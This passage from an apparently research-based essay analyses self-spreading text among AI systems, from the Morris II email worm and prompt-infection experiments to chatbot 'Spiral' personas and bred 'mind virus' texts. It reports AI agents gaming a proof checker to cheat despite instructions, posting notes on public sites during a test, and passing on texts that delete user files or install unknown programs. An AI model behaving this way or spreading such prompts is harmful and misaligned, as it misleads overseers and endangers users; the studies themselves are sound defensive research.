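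Other companies' models can reach the spiritual state too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for stable patterns of behaviour in debates between seven models on 20 controversial topics. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted their method and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the spiritual state in the first half of a conversation and stayed there. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which conversations counted. The four models may behave alike because they learned from similar text, but by then that text could have included descriptions of "spiritual bliss", in which case some of the resemblance would be due to copying.

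### Text that gets a model to repeat it

A self-copying prompt is text that leads a language model to reproduce it where another model will read it. This can work because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in the same prompt, and does not reliably distinguish them. An assistant may therefore follow instructions in an email it was only supposed to consult.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested a self-copying text, which they called Morris II after a program that spread across the internet in 1988. They simulated email assistants for 20 employees of the energy company Enron, using 100 real emails for each. Each assistant kept old emails in a database. When it drafted a new one, the software looked up stored emails that seemed relevant and added them to the model's prompt. If one of these contained the self-copying text, the model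 might repeat it in the draft, together with private information from other emails. The recipient's assistant would then store the email, and the process could repeat.

The text therefore had to be copied in two ways. The database returned it unchanged, but only if the software selected it from the other emails. The model then had to reproduce it, and Cohen and colleagues counted this as a success only if the new text was identical to the old. When the prompt contained 20 stored emails, the whole process worked for about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts that the assistant wrote.

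Whether the text would spread depends on how many suitable recipients it reaches. Suppose an infected assistant drafts 20 emails, each to a different person with the same kind of assistant. The reproduction number is 20 × 0.2 = 4. If only one recipient in ten has such an assistant, the number falls to 0.4 and the text dies out. Real users might also notice a strange passage in a draft and delete it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment shows such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email systems.

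Once the software had retrieved the text, the models copied it very accurately. Cohen and colleagues passed it along chains of 20 employees, and it was still intact and working more than 90 per cent of the time up to the eleventh employee. By the twentieth, the success rate was between 40 and 80 per cent, depending on how many other emails were in the prompt. In a comparison of models, the rate stayed near 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even 64 per cent after 20 steps means about 98 per cent per step, compared with 89 per cent for the Facebook post about health care.

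### Storage and repetition

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) came closer to separating the two kinds of copying. They set up groups of agents that worked on a task in turn, for example reading a document, summarising it and editing the result. In some groups, every agent could see the full message history, so the software delivered the harmful text to all of them whether or not any model repeated it. In others, agents saw only part of the history, so the text's spread depended much more on each model repeating it to the next. Lee and Tiwari also compared self-copying text with text that told the first agent to pass on an order but not to reproduce the whole message.

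When the agents shared a history, the self-copying text usually did better than the non-copying text, by about 14 per cent with GPT-4o and 209 per cent with GPT-3.5. The exception was a complicated attack that needed several agents to cooperate. In larger groups, the non-copying text was about 8 per cent more successful at this attack, probably because copying the message gave each agent one more thing to get wrong. Without a shared history, the self-copying text succeeded about 20 per cent less often, while the non-copying text rarely got past the second agent. This comparison, which researchers had never been able to make with chain letters, shows that the request for copies helped cause the spread, at least where no software was doing the copying.

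Some attempts failed because a model copied the text incompletely. This happened less often with GPT-4o than with the older, less capable GPT-3.5.

Lee and Tiwari then simulated small towns in which agents talked in random pairs and one agent started with the text. The text reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. This is fast, because if each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of carriers can at most double, so even perfect transmission would take at least four turns to reach 10 agents and six to reach 50.

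These agents had a memory system that retrieved only a few past events at a time. The text reached every agent only when it had a feature that made the system treat it as important. Without that feature, it died out after about three turns. Adding the feature therefore raised the text's reproduction number from below 1 to above 1, without benefiting the agents that carried the text.

Both experiments took place in simulations. *AgentWorm* (2026) later reported a self-copying attack that ran by itself, from the first infection through several rounds of spread, in an agent system of the size companies use.

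### Exact copies that somebody designed

The main model in the Morris II experiment was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is much older than the Gemini 3.0 Flash that lost two-thirds of the details in the Riverside story. The newer model was presumably no worse at repeating text, but Ghafouri and Ferrara had asked it for the important parts, whereas a self-copying prompt includes an instruction to repeat the exact words.

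A model chooses one item after another from a fixed list of words and word fragments, as Billy did with letters when he copied a misspelling from the blackboard. Verbatim repetition also meets Sperber's conditions for copying, because the model would not have produced that passage without the earlier text. In retold stories, only some details meet the conditions, such as the cost of the libraries.

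Selection also requires different versions that spread at different rates. Cohen and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they put various harmless openings in front of the same self-copying text. In one test, the software retrieved the email about 77 per cent of the time with the best opening and about 20 per cent with the worst. But people had written the openings, and the researchers counted a copy as a failure if a model had changed the core of the text. They noted that some altered versions would still have worked, but did not track whether any spread better than the original. The experiments therefore show replication, but not evolution by natural selection.

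Exact copies are easy to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that looks for similarities between a model's input and its output. It caught every self-copying email in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless ones. If such filters became common, they would favour prompts that models reworded at each step. But rewording would also expose the prompts to the kind of drift that removed most of the Riverside story, and they might lose the instruction that made models pass them on.

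Dennett's "who benefits?" question has a fairly ordinary answer here. An attacker might want to spread propaganda or embarrass the people whose assistants carry the text, while those people gain nothing and may have their private information exposed. Like a chain letter, Morris II needs nothing more from its author after the first message. The private information goes to whoever receives the next email, not back to the attacker, so the text could keep spreading after its author had stopped gaining anything from it. That continued spread would explain why the text was still around, but it contains instructions to copy itself because somebody wrote them.

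## Chatbot personas and agents' notes that spread without a designer (2025–2026)

In 2025 people began to notice that certain texts led chatbots to take on a particular kind of character, and that users then wrote and posted more such texts with the chatbots' help. Unlike Morris II, the trend seemed to have no designer. In 2026 researchers found thousands of notes that AI agents had left for one another on a public website without being asked to.

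Chatbot personas and agents' notes both seem to spread because of their own features, though other explanations are possible. Language models can produce similar text repeatedly without copying it, as Claude did when its conversations with itself drifted towards cosmic unity. An agent may also copy a note simply because it is useful.

### The awakened chatbots of 2025

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez investigated how chatbots interacted with users who had become psychotic. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, most of them on Reddit. Few of the users had become psychotic. Many more said that their chatbot had "awakened" and now had a persona, a character with its own name, voice and stated aims. These personas claimed to be self-aware, decorated their messages with alchemical symbols and wrote at length about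 "the Spiral", which seemed to stand for AI unity and consciousness. Lopez called them Spiral Personas.

Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a trickle over the next three months and a surge from the start of April. Nearly all of them began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, so its release can't explain the timing. Many people blamed an update in late April that made it flatter users too much, and others blamed a feature released on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats. Lopez thinks an update on 27 March is a more likely cause, because the surge began before the other two changes.

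Lopez describes a typical case month by month, but warns that the timing and order varied. In April a user reports an awakening. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun by pasting in a "seed", a text meant to bring out such a persona. In May the user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot wrote. By June the two are working on a project, such as writing new seeds, starting a forum or campaigning for AI rights. Some users also make a "spore", a record of a particular persona that lets them restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. By July the chatbot is writing almost everything the user posts. The excitement cooled in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although user protests led the company to restore the model within days.

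Unlike a self-copying prompt, a seed needs a person to spread it. The model doesn't have to repeat the seed word for word, as long as it produces a character that makes the user want to post a seed. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5 and got the right sort of persona about half the time. This suggests that seeds have some effect, but Lopez doesn't report trying other openings, such as an ordinary question about whether the model is conscious. If those had worked nearly as often, the seeds themselves would have had little effect.

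Lopez gathered the cases by searching public posts, which mostly finds people who promote a mystical chatbot. They leave hundreds of posts on Reddit, while people who enjoy one in private leave none. The search therefore can't show how many users with such a persona went on to recruit anyone, and without that count nobody can estimate a reproduction number. Lopez also lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but gives no comparison figures for other ChatGPT users.

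### The pattern and the persona

Lopez compared the relationship to symbiosis and called it parasitism when it harmed the user, which it seemed to do in most cases by reinforcing false beliefs. Lopez also thought that the aims belonged to the persona and that the model was mostly the material the persona was made of. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas also drew on biology but disagreed with Lopez about what the parasite was.

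Biologists who study a parasite first ask what is being copied, because natural selection acts on that. Douglas argues that here it is a pattern of information that can live in both people and models, and that the persona is a symptom of this pattern, much as a cough is a symptom of a cold. Posting manifestos all day is also a symptom, and it doesn't make the user the parasite.

A sincere and kindly persona can therefore belong to a pattern that does harm. Suppose one seed produces personas that are content for a chat to end, and another produces personas that express dread of it. Users who feel sorry for the frightened personas will save them, restore them elsewhere and share the seed. Frightened personas then become common because fear gets the seed copied, even if none of them is pretending or plans to spread. In Dennett's terms, the fear has a free-floating rationale. Douglas suggests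 that selection could even favour personas that really suffer, if models can. He would therefore judge a pattern by its effects on the people and models that carry it, not by how nice the persona seems.

The distinction is useful, but it makes the replicator harder to identify. A seed is a specific text, so anyone can check whether two seeds match. Douglas's pattern also includes ways of talking and behaving that might appear in many chats without anyone having passed them on. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, points out that Lopez's own evidence shows the model plays a large role. Other models could keep a Spiral Persona going, but most started in GPT-4o because of how it was trained, not because of any persona.

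### How the route should affect harm

Dennett had predicted that harmful habits would tend to grow milder. Douglas, following parasitologists, thinks this depends on how the pattern spreads between hosts.

In an invented example, users of a gentle persona each recruit 0.012 new users a day for 100 days, which gives a reproduction number of 1.2. Users of a more intense persona recruit 0.03 a day, but they break down or lose interest after 20 days, so the number is 0.6 and the pattern dies out. Suppose that each intense user also leaves one post a day online, and that each post brings in another 0.06 users over the years it stays up. The twenty posts raise the reproduction number by 1.2 to 1.8, so the pattern spreads whatever happens to the users who wrote them.

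Douglas therefore expects patterns that depend on long private relationships to be fairly mild, because the user has to keep coming back. Patterns that spread through promotion on Reddit or Discord can do more harm, since the user needs to function only long enough to post. A visibly unwell person may persuade fewer people, though a dramatic breakdown also attracts attention. A manifesto that influences a future model through its training data can do so even if its author does nothing more after uploading it. If models pass a pattern directly to one another, its spread doesn't depend on people, so selection doesn't limit how much it harms them.

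The argument is about how much harm a pattern can do and still spread. Patterns that spread by routes permitting more harm won't necessarily be harmful, because selection favours harm only where it comes with something that produces more copies. Douglas had three parasitologists read the post, and they found it broadly sensible as parasitology. Whether chatbot personas behave like parasites is a separate question, which he tried to make testable.

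### Predictions for late 2026

His main prediction, made in February 2026, was that distinct strains would appear within about a year. Some would maintain long relationships and others would burn out quickly, and they would suit different platforms and kinds of people. He wrote that if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Finding that single personas commonly used several routes at once would also count against the theory, because parasites tend to specialise.

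Lopez's cases, from 2025, did not at first support this prediction. The users often combined several projects, so one persona might have its own forum, a set of seeds and a manifesto meant for future models. Specialisation could have come later, but it would have needed many rounds of copying. In the discussion under Douglas's post, one reader argued, from impression rather than a count, that new cases had stopped appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone. If that is right, there were probably too few hosts for strains to develop. Douglas had said that strains would take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, and he accepted that parasitology would then be of little use for predicting it.

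He made three other predictions:

- Features that help a persona spread, such as a wish for continuity and a habit of writing seeds, would survive the move from one model to another, while decorations such as spirals would drift or disappear.
- If AI companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would appear, perhaps within months.
- Cases would divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between.

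These predictions are harder to test. Douglas adds that spirals may help after all, so the theory fits whether they last or not. Subtler personas could also appear because users or models deliberately disguised them, so he says researchers would have to look for signs of selection rather than careful planning. He expects that we would never hear about the mildest cases.

### Copied, or produced afresh?

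Some of Lopez's own observations suggest that copying played a small part. Users were upset to find that other people had posted "their" insights, and suspected theft or a leak. More likely, GPT-4o had given similar insights to many people separately. Lopez, too, concluded that the main themes had arisen independently in most cases. The few personas that opposed the Spiral seemed to be echoing users who opposed it.

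Users' motives also matter. One commenter on Lopez's post compared it to describing Christianity as a strange text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. If users thought the persona was a conscious being in trouble, they had an obvious reason to post on its behalf. Another commenter preferred to leave the beliefs out, since such claims would spread whether or not they were true. The first answered that predicting which texts will spread requires knowing why people choose to pass them on. Lopez replied that users were moved by self-importance as well as kindness, and that an ant could feel wonderful about its fungus and still have a parasite. That is true, but the fungus affects the ant regardless of what the ant believes. Kronfeldner's dilemma for memeticists applies here too, because explaining the spread by what users believed and enjoyed is the traditional approach.

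A third explanation is that GPT-4o learned this behavior in training, which would not require any idea to spread from one chat to another. The reader who thought that new cases had stopped argued that vaguely spiritual talk is common in the text that models learn from and that a certain kind of user loves it. On this account, a company that trains a model to win approval will teach it to talk this way whenever a conversation leans in that direction.

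The timing fits all of these explanations. An update reaches every user at once, so it can cause a sudden rise without contagion. But it could also have made existing seeds more effective and pushed their reproduction number above 1. The decline doesn't settle the question either, because withdrawing GPT-4o would have removed both the main source of new personas and the main host for copied ones. The decline is, however, evidence against the idea that personas could easily survive by moving to other models.

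Copying and independent origin can also occur together. In a footnote, Douglas compares the pattern to a prion, a misfolded protein that can arise by itself and then make other proteins misfold in the same way. The best evidence of how many personas began in each way would be a shared detail that nobody would invent twice, like "Carlo Dadditt" in the chain letters. General talk of flames, spirals and awakening is too easy to reinvent to help, but peculiar lines of pseudo-code in the seeds might be useful if researchers traced them through dated posts.

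Lopez had noticed personas using the word "ache" for what seemed to be the lack of any existence beyond the end of a chat, but did not know whether they had copied it. The blog reply proposes two experiments to find out. In the first, researchers would ask models from before the boom neutral questions about the end of a chat. If those models also used the word, it could not have come from the Spiral posts. In the second, researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes those posts, and ask both the same questions.

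Lopez ran one small test relevant to copying. Personas sometimes posted messages made entirely of emoji and other symbols, and Lopez asked several models to translate one, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. Most of the translations mentioned minds not being chained or confined, but they otherwise differed a good deal, and one response described the message as meaningless. Lopez concluded that the symbols carried some meaning with poor fidelity. The shared theme is weak evidence for this, since a model might produce a translation about freedom for any mysterious message addressed to an AI.

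### Spread through training data and memory

Many of the manifestos Lopez found had the stated purpose of getting Spiral ideas into the training data of later models. Douglas notes that this could happen without anyone intending it, because companies train models on internet text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues more generally that what people write about AI can be self-fulfilling, because models trained on it come to behave as described.

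This route would make the origin of later personas very hard to trace. A model trained after April 2025 may talk about an ache because it learned from posts about the ache, and this may then look like independent confirmation. Selection also works poorly through this route, because a manifesto is one text among billions, a model seldom reproduces such a text exactly, and companies release new models only every few months. Seeds that people post every day get much quicker feedback.

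Ideas could spread faster through a model's memory. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), by Alex Mallen, considers AI systems that can leave information for later copies of themselves through stored notes, a shared workspace, or frequent retraining on recent text. Mallen imagines a model that only occasionally cares about the welfare of AIs and, when it does, leaves a note urging later copies to care too. A copy without long-term goals has no reason to leave such a note, so the goals that spread will tend to be the ones that give a model a reason to spread them. As these goals spread, an AI that passed every test before its release could change afterwards.

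Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post argued that selection among stored notes would probably be weaker than selection during training, so the notes would be unlikely to produce a desire for power if training hadn't already done so. The risk also depends on later copies accepting what they read, but they might ignore the note or report it.

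### Notes on a German wiki

A year later, agents did leave notes in a shared workspace that nobody had given them. On 4 September 2026, Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* described more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two other researchers had found the edits. According to Clark's *Import AI 472*, OpenAI later acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident".

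OpenAI was giving the agents a timed test that required looking up figures on public statistics websites. Each agent answered a series of similar questions over an hour or two and then lost its memory. Different agents got the same series at different times, so one that had reached the fourth question could leave its answer for others still on the second. When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages, one agent told readers where to look if its page vanished.

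The archive records every version of each page, so researchers could compare what an agent wrote with what it could have read beforehand. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines how agents chose which page to write on, what username to take and how to word a note. In each case, an agent's probability of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what was in view. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs.

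The formula for wording is much like the one for the story with two endings. It assumes that an agent sometimes writes one of two forms out of habit, whatever is on the page, and otherwise follows the page. The influence of the page is 1 minus the combined rate of the two habits. In the story it was 0.5. It averaged 0.91 for two pairs of terms that agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question, and 0.72 for typing habits, such as writing "confirmed" in capitals. Agents therefore seem to have copied the new terms more closely than wording where the model already tended toward one form, as Sperber's theory would suggest.

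Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, is more cautious about calling this copying. When a label for the question number was already on the page, 92 per cent of newcomers used one in their first note, compared with 36 per cent when it wasn't. But of the 664 newcomers who used a label, 249 had none on their page to copy, and most of those had just created the page themselves. They might have seen one elsewhere on the wiki. Page-request records show that 40 per cent of these newcomers had previously requested another page with a label, but so had 32 per cent of newcomers who didn't use one. Lütje first read such differences as signs of transmission but later withdrew that interpretation. "R4" is also an obvious abbreviation for "round 4", so many agents could have thought of it independently.

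The page names are a clearer case of independent origin. Agents proposed four schemes for naming pages so that others could find them, but few agents used any of the schemes. The names that worked combined the data source, topic, date and question number, all of which were in every agent's instructions. Agents used one such pattern under 115 usernames, though nobody had proposed it. Agents with the same task could arrive at the same page name without reading anything on the wiki.

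The tasks may also explain some of what looks like fashion in usernames. Agents working on the same questions would tend to end up on the same pages and choose similar words even if they ignored one another. De Marzo and colleagues report that "OECD" was popular on 20 June and suggest that nothing set such popular names apart except that somebody had used them first, but the OECD was also one of the sources that the questions were about.

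Where the agents did copy, there is little sign that some versions spread because they were better at spreading. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the popularity of different parts of usernames with a model in which newcomers copy recent ones at random and invent something new 7 per cent of the time. As with the posts on Facebook, luck and an early start were enough to explain what became popular. The notes offered answers to agents that needed them, and Lütje found none that were addressed to future agents or included a request to be passed on. It isn't clear that the notes helped, since Lütje found no reliable link in 510 groups of agents between cooperating and getting further in the test, and no agent reported learning whether an answer was right. But an agent trying to pass a test has a reason to use such notes whether or not they work.

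Nobody has established how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists a hidden channel between agents, shared instructions and independent discovery as possible explanations, and says that the agents' convergence alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten other sites. This would be consistent with agents habitually looking for any site that accepts text, though they could also have told one another where to go.

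### Cheating in a swarm of mathematicians

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models adopt bad behaviour from others. On normal tasks, the models took a prohibited action in 0 to 5 per cent of cases. When the researchers gave them a record of somebody else's misconduct, presented as work in progress, and told them to continue, the rate rose to between 40 and 95 per cent. Asking directly for the same harmful result was less effective. Because the researchers supplied the record themselves, the experiment shows how readily models follow a bad example, but it doesn't show that the behaviour would spread from agent to agent.

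The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind study in which researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. A program checked each proof and put the accepted ones in a library that every agent could read. After about an hour, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw that made the checker accept worthless proofs. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used the flaw to "solve" the other 34.

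The evidence of copying is better here than on the wiki, because some agents wrote down where they got the method. One of them in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, quoted by skybrian, noticed in the library that others were getting away with it and "joined the race". The checker accepted worthless proofs of problems that honest agents couldn't solve, and every accepted proof became an example for others to study, which helped the method spread.

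But the contest's rules explain why agents wanted the method. Only the first agent to submit a proof got credit, and the problem then closed to everyone else, so an honest agent could lose a problem to a cheating one that had done far less work.

 

Clark quotes the study's finding that some agents began cheating after others had repeatedly beaten their genuine proofs this way. The 14 agents that cheated gained by it under the contest's rules, so the answer to "who benefits?" is the agents, at least in terms of their scores.

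Another 24 agents opposed the cheating by warning others, filing complaints or stopping work in protest, though nobody was reading the complaints at the time. Several had detected the fraud independently, so their resistance didn't depend on copying a warning. The remaining 62 never noticed it. Rerunning the swarm with the same flaw and open library, but crediting every correct proof instead of only the first, would show how much of the spread was due to the contest.

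## Experiments with self-spreading ideas among AI agents (2026)

Agents in Google DeepMind's contest copied the cheating method to gain points, and the notes on the German wiki offered answers to a test. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) planted dozens of ideas among agents to test whether ideas can spread without such incentives. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. Unlike Dawkins's mind viruses, theirs need not be harmful, and one was a love of whales.

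### Six agents on a coding project

In one setting, six agents had 30 turns each. Five of them worked through a shared list of programming tasks. They could edit shared files and message one another privately, and each had a memory file for its own notes. The sixth agent had no programming tasks and could only send messages. Its instructions described a cause, and its job was to win the others over to it.

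The causes were whale welfare, AI welfare, one country's dominance over the rest of the world, and AI supremacy over humans. At the end, the software sent the five agents a warning that it was about to erase their conversations and gave them one last chance to write down what mattered to them. Another language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection.

The idea of AI welfare spread among agents running on every model in the comparison except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not write about it in their memory files. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

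In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents became so interested in whales that they wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, but they had no email. One noted in its memory that "the whale knows more than we can code". In another run, Gemini 3 Flash agents stopped their programming work to work for AI supremacy. They wrote manifestos and edited a start-up file so that the message would keep appearing. Agents with harmful causes also often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who hadn't joined. More serious actions were rare, but in one trial out of 20, an agent sent commands to the cloud service it was running on.

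It is hard to tell how much of this was copying. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, an agent had to add its own arguments or projects, and it could draw on everything the model had learned about whales in training. In Sperber's terms, the message triggered much of the material that counted as infection rather than supplying it.

The planted agent could also message all five other agents, so it may have converted most of them itself. When it could reach only one agent, which then had to persuade the rest, the causes seldom spread beyond that agent.

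### A chain of strangers

The researchers designed their other setting to test whether an idea could persist without its first carrier. Each agent had its own computer. The software paired the agents, gave each agent ten turns, and then erased the conversation, leaving only their files.

One of these files, called SOUL.md, contained the agent's standing instructions. The software inserted this file into the prompt at the start of every session, and the agent could rewrite it. Papadopoulos and colleagues borrowed this arrangement from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. An agent could carry an idea into its next meeting only by writing it down.

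The researchers put a text in the first agent's standing instructions and had that agent meet a batch of fresh agents in separate conversations. A language model then examined the fresh agents' files. An agent counted as infected if its files contained both the idea and enough direction to make the agent pass it on. The infected agents then met the next batch, and so on. Each round is called a hop.

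The share of fresh agents infected at each hop estimates *p*, the probability that a carrier infects an agent it meets. The idea will tend to spread if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* agents, because its reproduction number, the number of meetings multiplied by *p*, then exceeds 1.

Some of the texts contained instructions for a specific task, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency. In tests of these texts, 88 per cent of infected agents kept the text in their standing instructions and infected 55 per cent of the agents they met. The other 12 per cent kept it in another file and infected 17 per cent. For the text to spread, a carrier that keeps it in its standing instructions therefore needs to meet two agents, while any other carrier needs to meet six.

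Most of the difference came from carriers that failed to bring the text up. This happened in 23 per cent of meetings when the text was in the standing instructions and in 68 per cent when it was elsewhere. When the carrier did try, the success rates were about 71 and 55 per cent. The standing instructions seem to have helped mainly by reminding the agent of the text every time it started up.

### Breeding the texts

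Papadopoulos and colleagues could not predict which texts would spread, so they bred them. They began with texts written by a language model, tested each one in short runs, then showed the results to Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and asked it for better variants. The texts that spread best became the parents of the next generation. For the chain, they tested nine texts at a time and kept three, usually for up to 14 generations. They also marked down any text that closely resembled one they had already kept, to keep the population varied. If a text did well over two hops, they then tested it over five.

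This resembles the breeding of dachshunds more than Spiegelman's test tube, because Kimi read transcripts of failed attempts and deliberately revised the texts, and the researchers decided what counted as success. The texts unsurprisingly spread, since they were bred to do so, and how they spread depended on what the researchers rewarded.

### Drift towards the agreeable, and the demand for exact copies

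When the researchers moved the ideological texts from the coding project into the chain, they at first counted an agent as infected if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, even if the message had changed. To measure how much of the ideology was left, they asked infected agents questions such as how to argue with a friend who thought China was superior, and scored the answers from 0 to 2.

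Texts for three of the six ideologies, which included Chinese, American and German dominance as separate ideologies, lasted ten hops, but their scores were low and kept falling. Even when the researchers later bred texts in the chain itself, some kept infecting agents just as well while the ideology faded. One text began by telling agents that they owed their existence to American technology. Later in the chain, agents were telling one another that they depended on the Linux computers they ran on, and they no longer mentioned America. A text about AI welfare lost its position on AI rights and became a custom of treating the next mind one meets as real. Some agents carrying AI supremacy texts ended up waiting for humans to give them goals.

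Attraction theory predicts this sort of drift, and the researchers' two explanations for it match the theory's two kinds of factor, ecological and psychological. The ecological factor, which lies in the agents' surroundings, was OpenClaw's default advice to be helpful. The fresh agents' standing instructions already contained this advice, and many agents, especially those running on Haiku, were reluctant to delete it, so they blended the new message with it. The psychological factor, or the nearest thing to one in a language model, was that the agents passed the message on in their own words, usually shortening it and often moving it towards something they accepted more readily.

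Selection may have contributed too. In the bloodletting experiments, every version of the story had exactly one successor. In this chain, agents that rejected a message dropped out, so a version that many agents rejected left fewer successors. Mild messages could have taken over partly because agents refused the harsh ones. To separate the two processes, researchers would need to compare what each carrier received with what it sent, and count how often agents refused each version.

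The request to pass something on survived best. Nobody had set out to promote Linux, and the agents gained nothing by mentioning it to strangers. When Dennett asked who benefits, he had in mind cases like this, where no host or author seems to gain from what is spreading. The example is modest, however, because the researchers had planted the original request and the agents had almost nothing else to do.

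The researchers then bred new texts in the chain, favoring those whose ideology stayed intact over two hops. Texts with instructions to copy them word for word now did best. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to a quine, a computer program that outputs its own code. Gemini 3 Flash agents often agreed to replace their standing instructions with the whole text. Haiku agents agreed less often, so the successful texts told them to store the message in extra files and pass those on verbatim. Some of the new texts kept most of their ideology for ten hops, but many that had done well over two hops lost it in longer chains.

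Texts passed on in this way are replicators in Dawkins's sense, and they meet Sperber's conditions for copying. But the researchers supplied the reward for an intact message, and nothing else in the chain favoured a message about America over one about Linux. Accurate copying preserved the particular message but was not needed for spreading, since the earlier texts had kept spreading without it.

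The texts with instructions to perform a specific action also came to include instructions to copy them exactly. Their infection rates fell slightly at the second hop, when they mixed with the default instructions, and then stayed roughly level. Here too the researchers had rewarded a fixed result, because a text got full marks only if the agents performed the action.

### Adaptation over 20 hops

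Agents sometimes changed a text even when it told them to copy it exactly. To test whether such changes could make a text spread better, the researchers ran four of the action texts for 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop. Between hops, they erased everything except the standing instructions so that they had only one file to compare.

All four texts survived. The one that told agents to secretly label a programmer's files and the one that told them to delete a user's files changed little. Altered versions of both appeared, but most died out, and nearly all the final copies matched the originals. Most copies of the text that told agents to install a program from an unknown source kept only part of the original. Copies of the cryptocurrency advertisement split into two groups, one fairly close to the original and the other almost entirely rewritten.

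The researchers then tested the surviving versions on 50 fresh agents each. Some versions of the advertisement and of the installation text infected more agents than the originals. Some of the successful changes added a claim that a particular agent had introduced the text and could be trusted. Others added a growing list of the agents that had passed it on, like the lists of senders on luck letters. Some replaced an order with a suggestion. A few versions of the advertisement included an invitation to alter the text, which would have produced more variation for selection to act on.

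Unlike the experiment with Morris II, the self-copying email text, these runs therefore meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

The improvements themselves are less certain. If a version's true infection rate is 50 per cent, a test on 50 agents will typically be off by about seven percentage points, and the best of several versions will look better than it is. The changes were also not random, because an agent that softens an order probably produces wording that another copy of the same model will also favour. The model's bias toward certain wording could then produce the improvement, and selection would only preserve it.

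### Which agents passed the texts on

Susceptibility to the action texts depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put one of the texts in the first agent's standing instructions, that agent deleted it and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its standing instructions were otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the coding project, but it passed on the action texts about as readily as Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that an agent that refuses one harmful idea may still accept another that looks like routine maintenance.

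The comparison is somewhat biased against Haiku, because the researchers had bred the action texts on it. They also tried to breed texts on Sonnet 4.6, including harmless ones, but failed because Sonnet rejected the self-copying itself.

Harmful content usually spread less well than harmless content. Haiku agents never passed on an ideology that the researchers classed as misaligned, and breeding never produced a text that got them to leak secrets. They did pass on the text about deleting a user's files, which presented the deletion as tidying up after somebody who no longer used the computer. Whether agents went along with a text depended on how harmful the action seemed to them, which the text could influence.

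The spread also depended on the agents' circumstances. Agents with blank standing instructions were the easiest to infect. Giving agents programming tasks reduced the spread, mostly by distracting them, as a carrier would find its old project files and resume work without mentioning the text. A distinctive personality gave no protection. One agent that talked like a pirate installed the program and promised, in character, to pass the text on. But when agents were told in the prompt that the other agent came from a social network, they became more suspicious and infection rates dropped a lot.

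A short warning worked best. The researchers added a paragraph to the standing instructions saying that some agents carried mind viruses, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. The action texts stopped spreading completely. The researchers then tried for 15 generations to breed texts that could overcome the warning in Haiku, testing more than 150. None got past the first hop. Only one version of the advertisement could infect a warned agent at all, and it did so about 5 per cent of the time.

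The warning probably works so well because it describes an open request for copies, which every successful text needed and a warned agent could recognise. Agents tended to forget a text that lacked a clear instruction to pass it on. However, a warned agent might also refuse legitimate requests of this kind, such as a security notice that everyone on a project needs to see.

Some warned agents persuaded carriers to delete the text and write notes about how they had been fooled, so resistance spread from one agent to another too. Dennett would presumably have counted this resistance as a meme that helps its hosts.

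### A preference for lions

An idea that the messages never mention might get past such a warning. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thought Virus*, using strange associations that language models make between numbers and preferences. For example, prompting Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers found such numbers by trying every one from 000 to 999.

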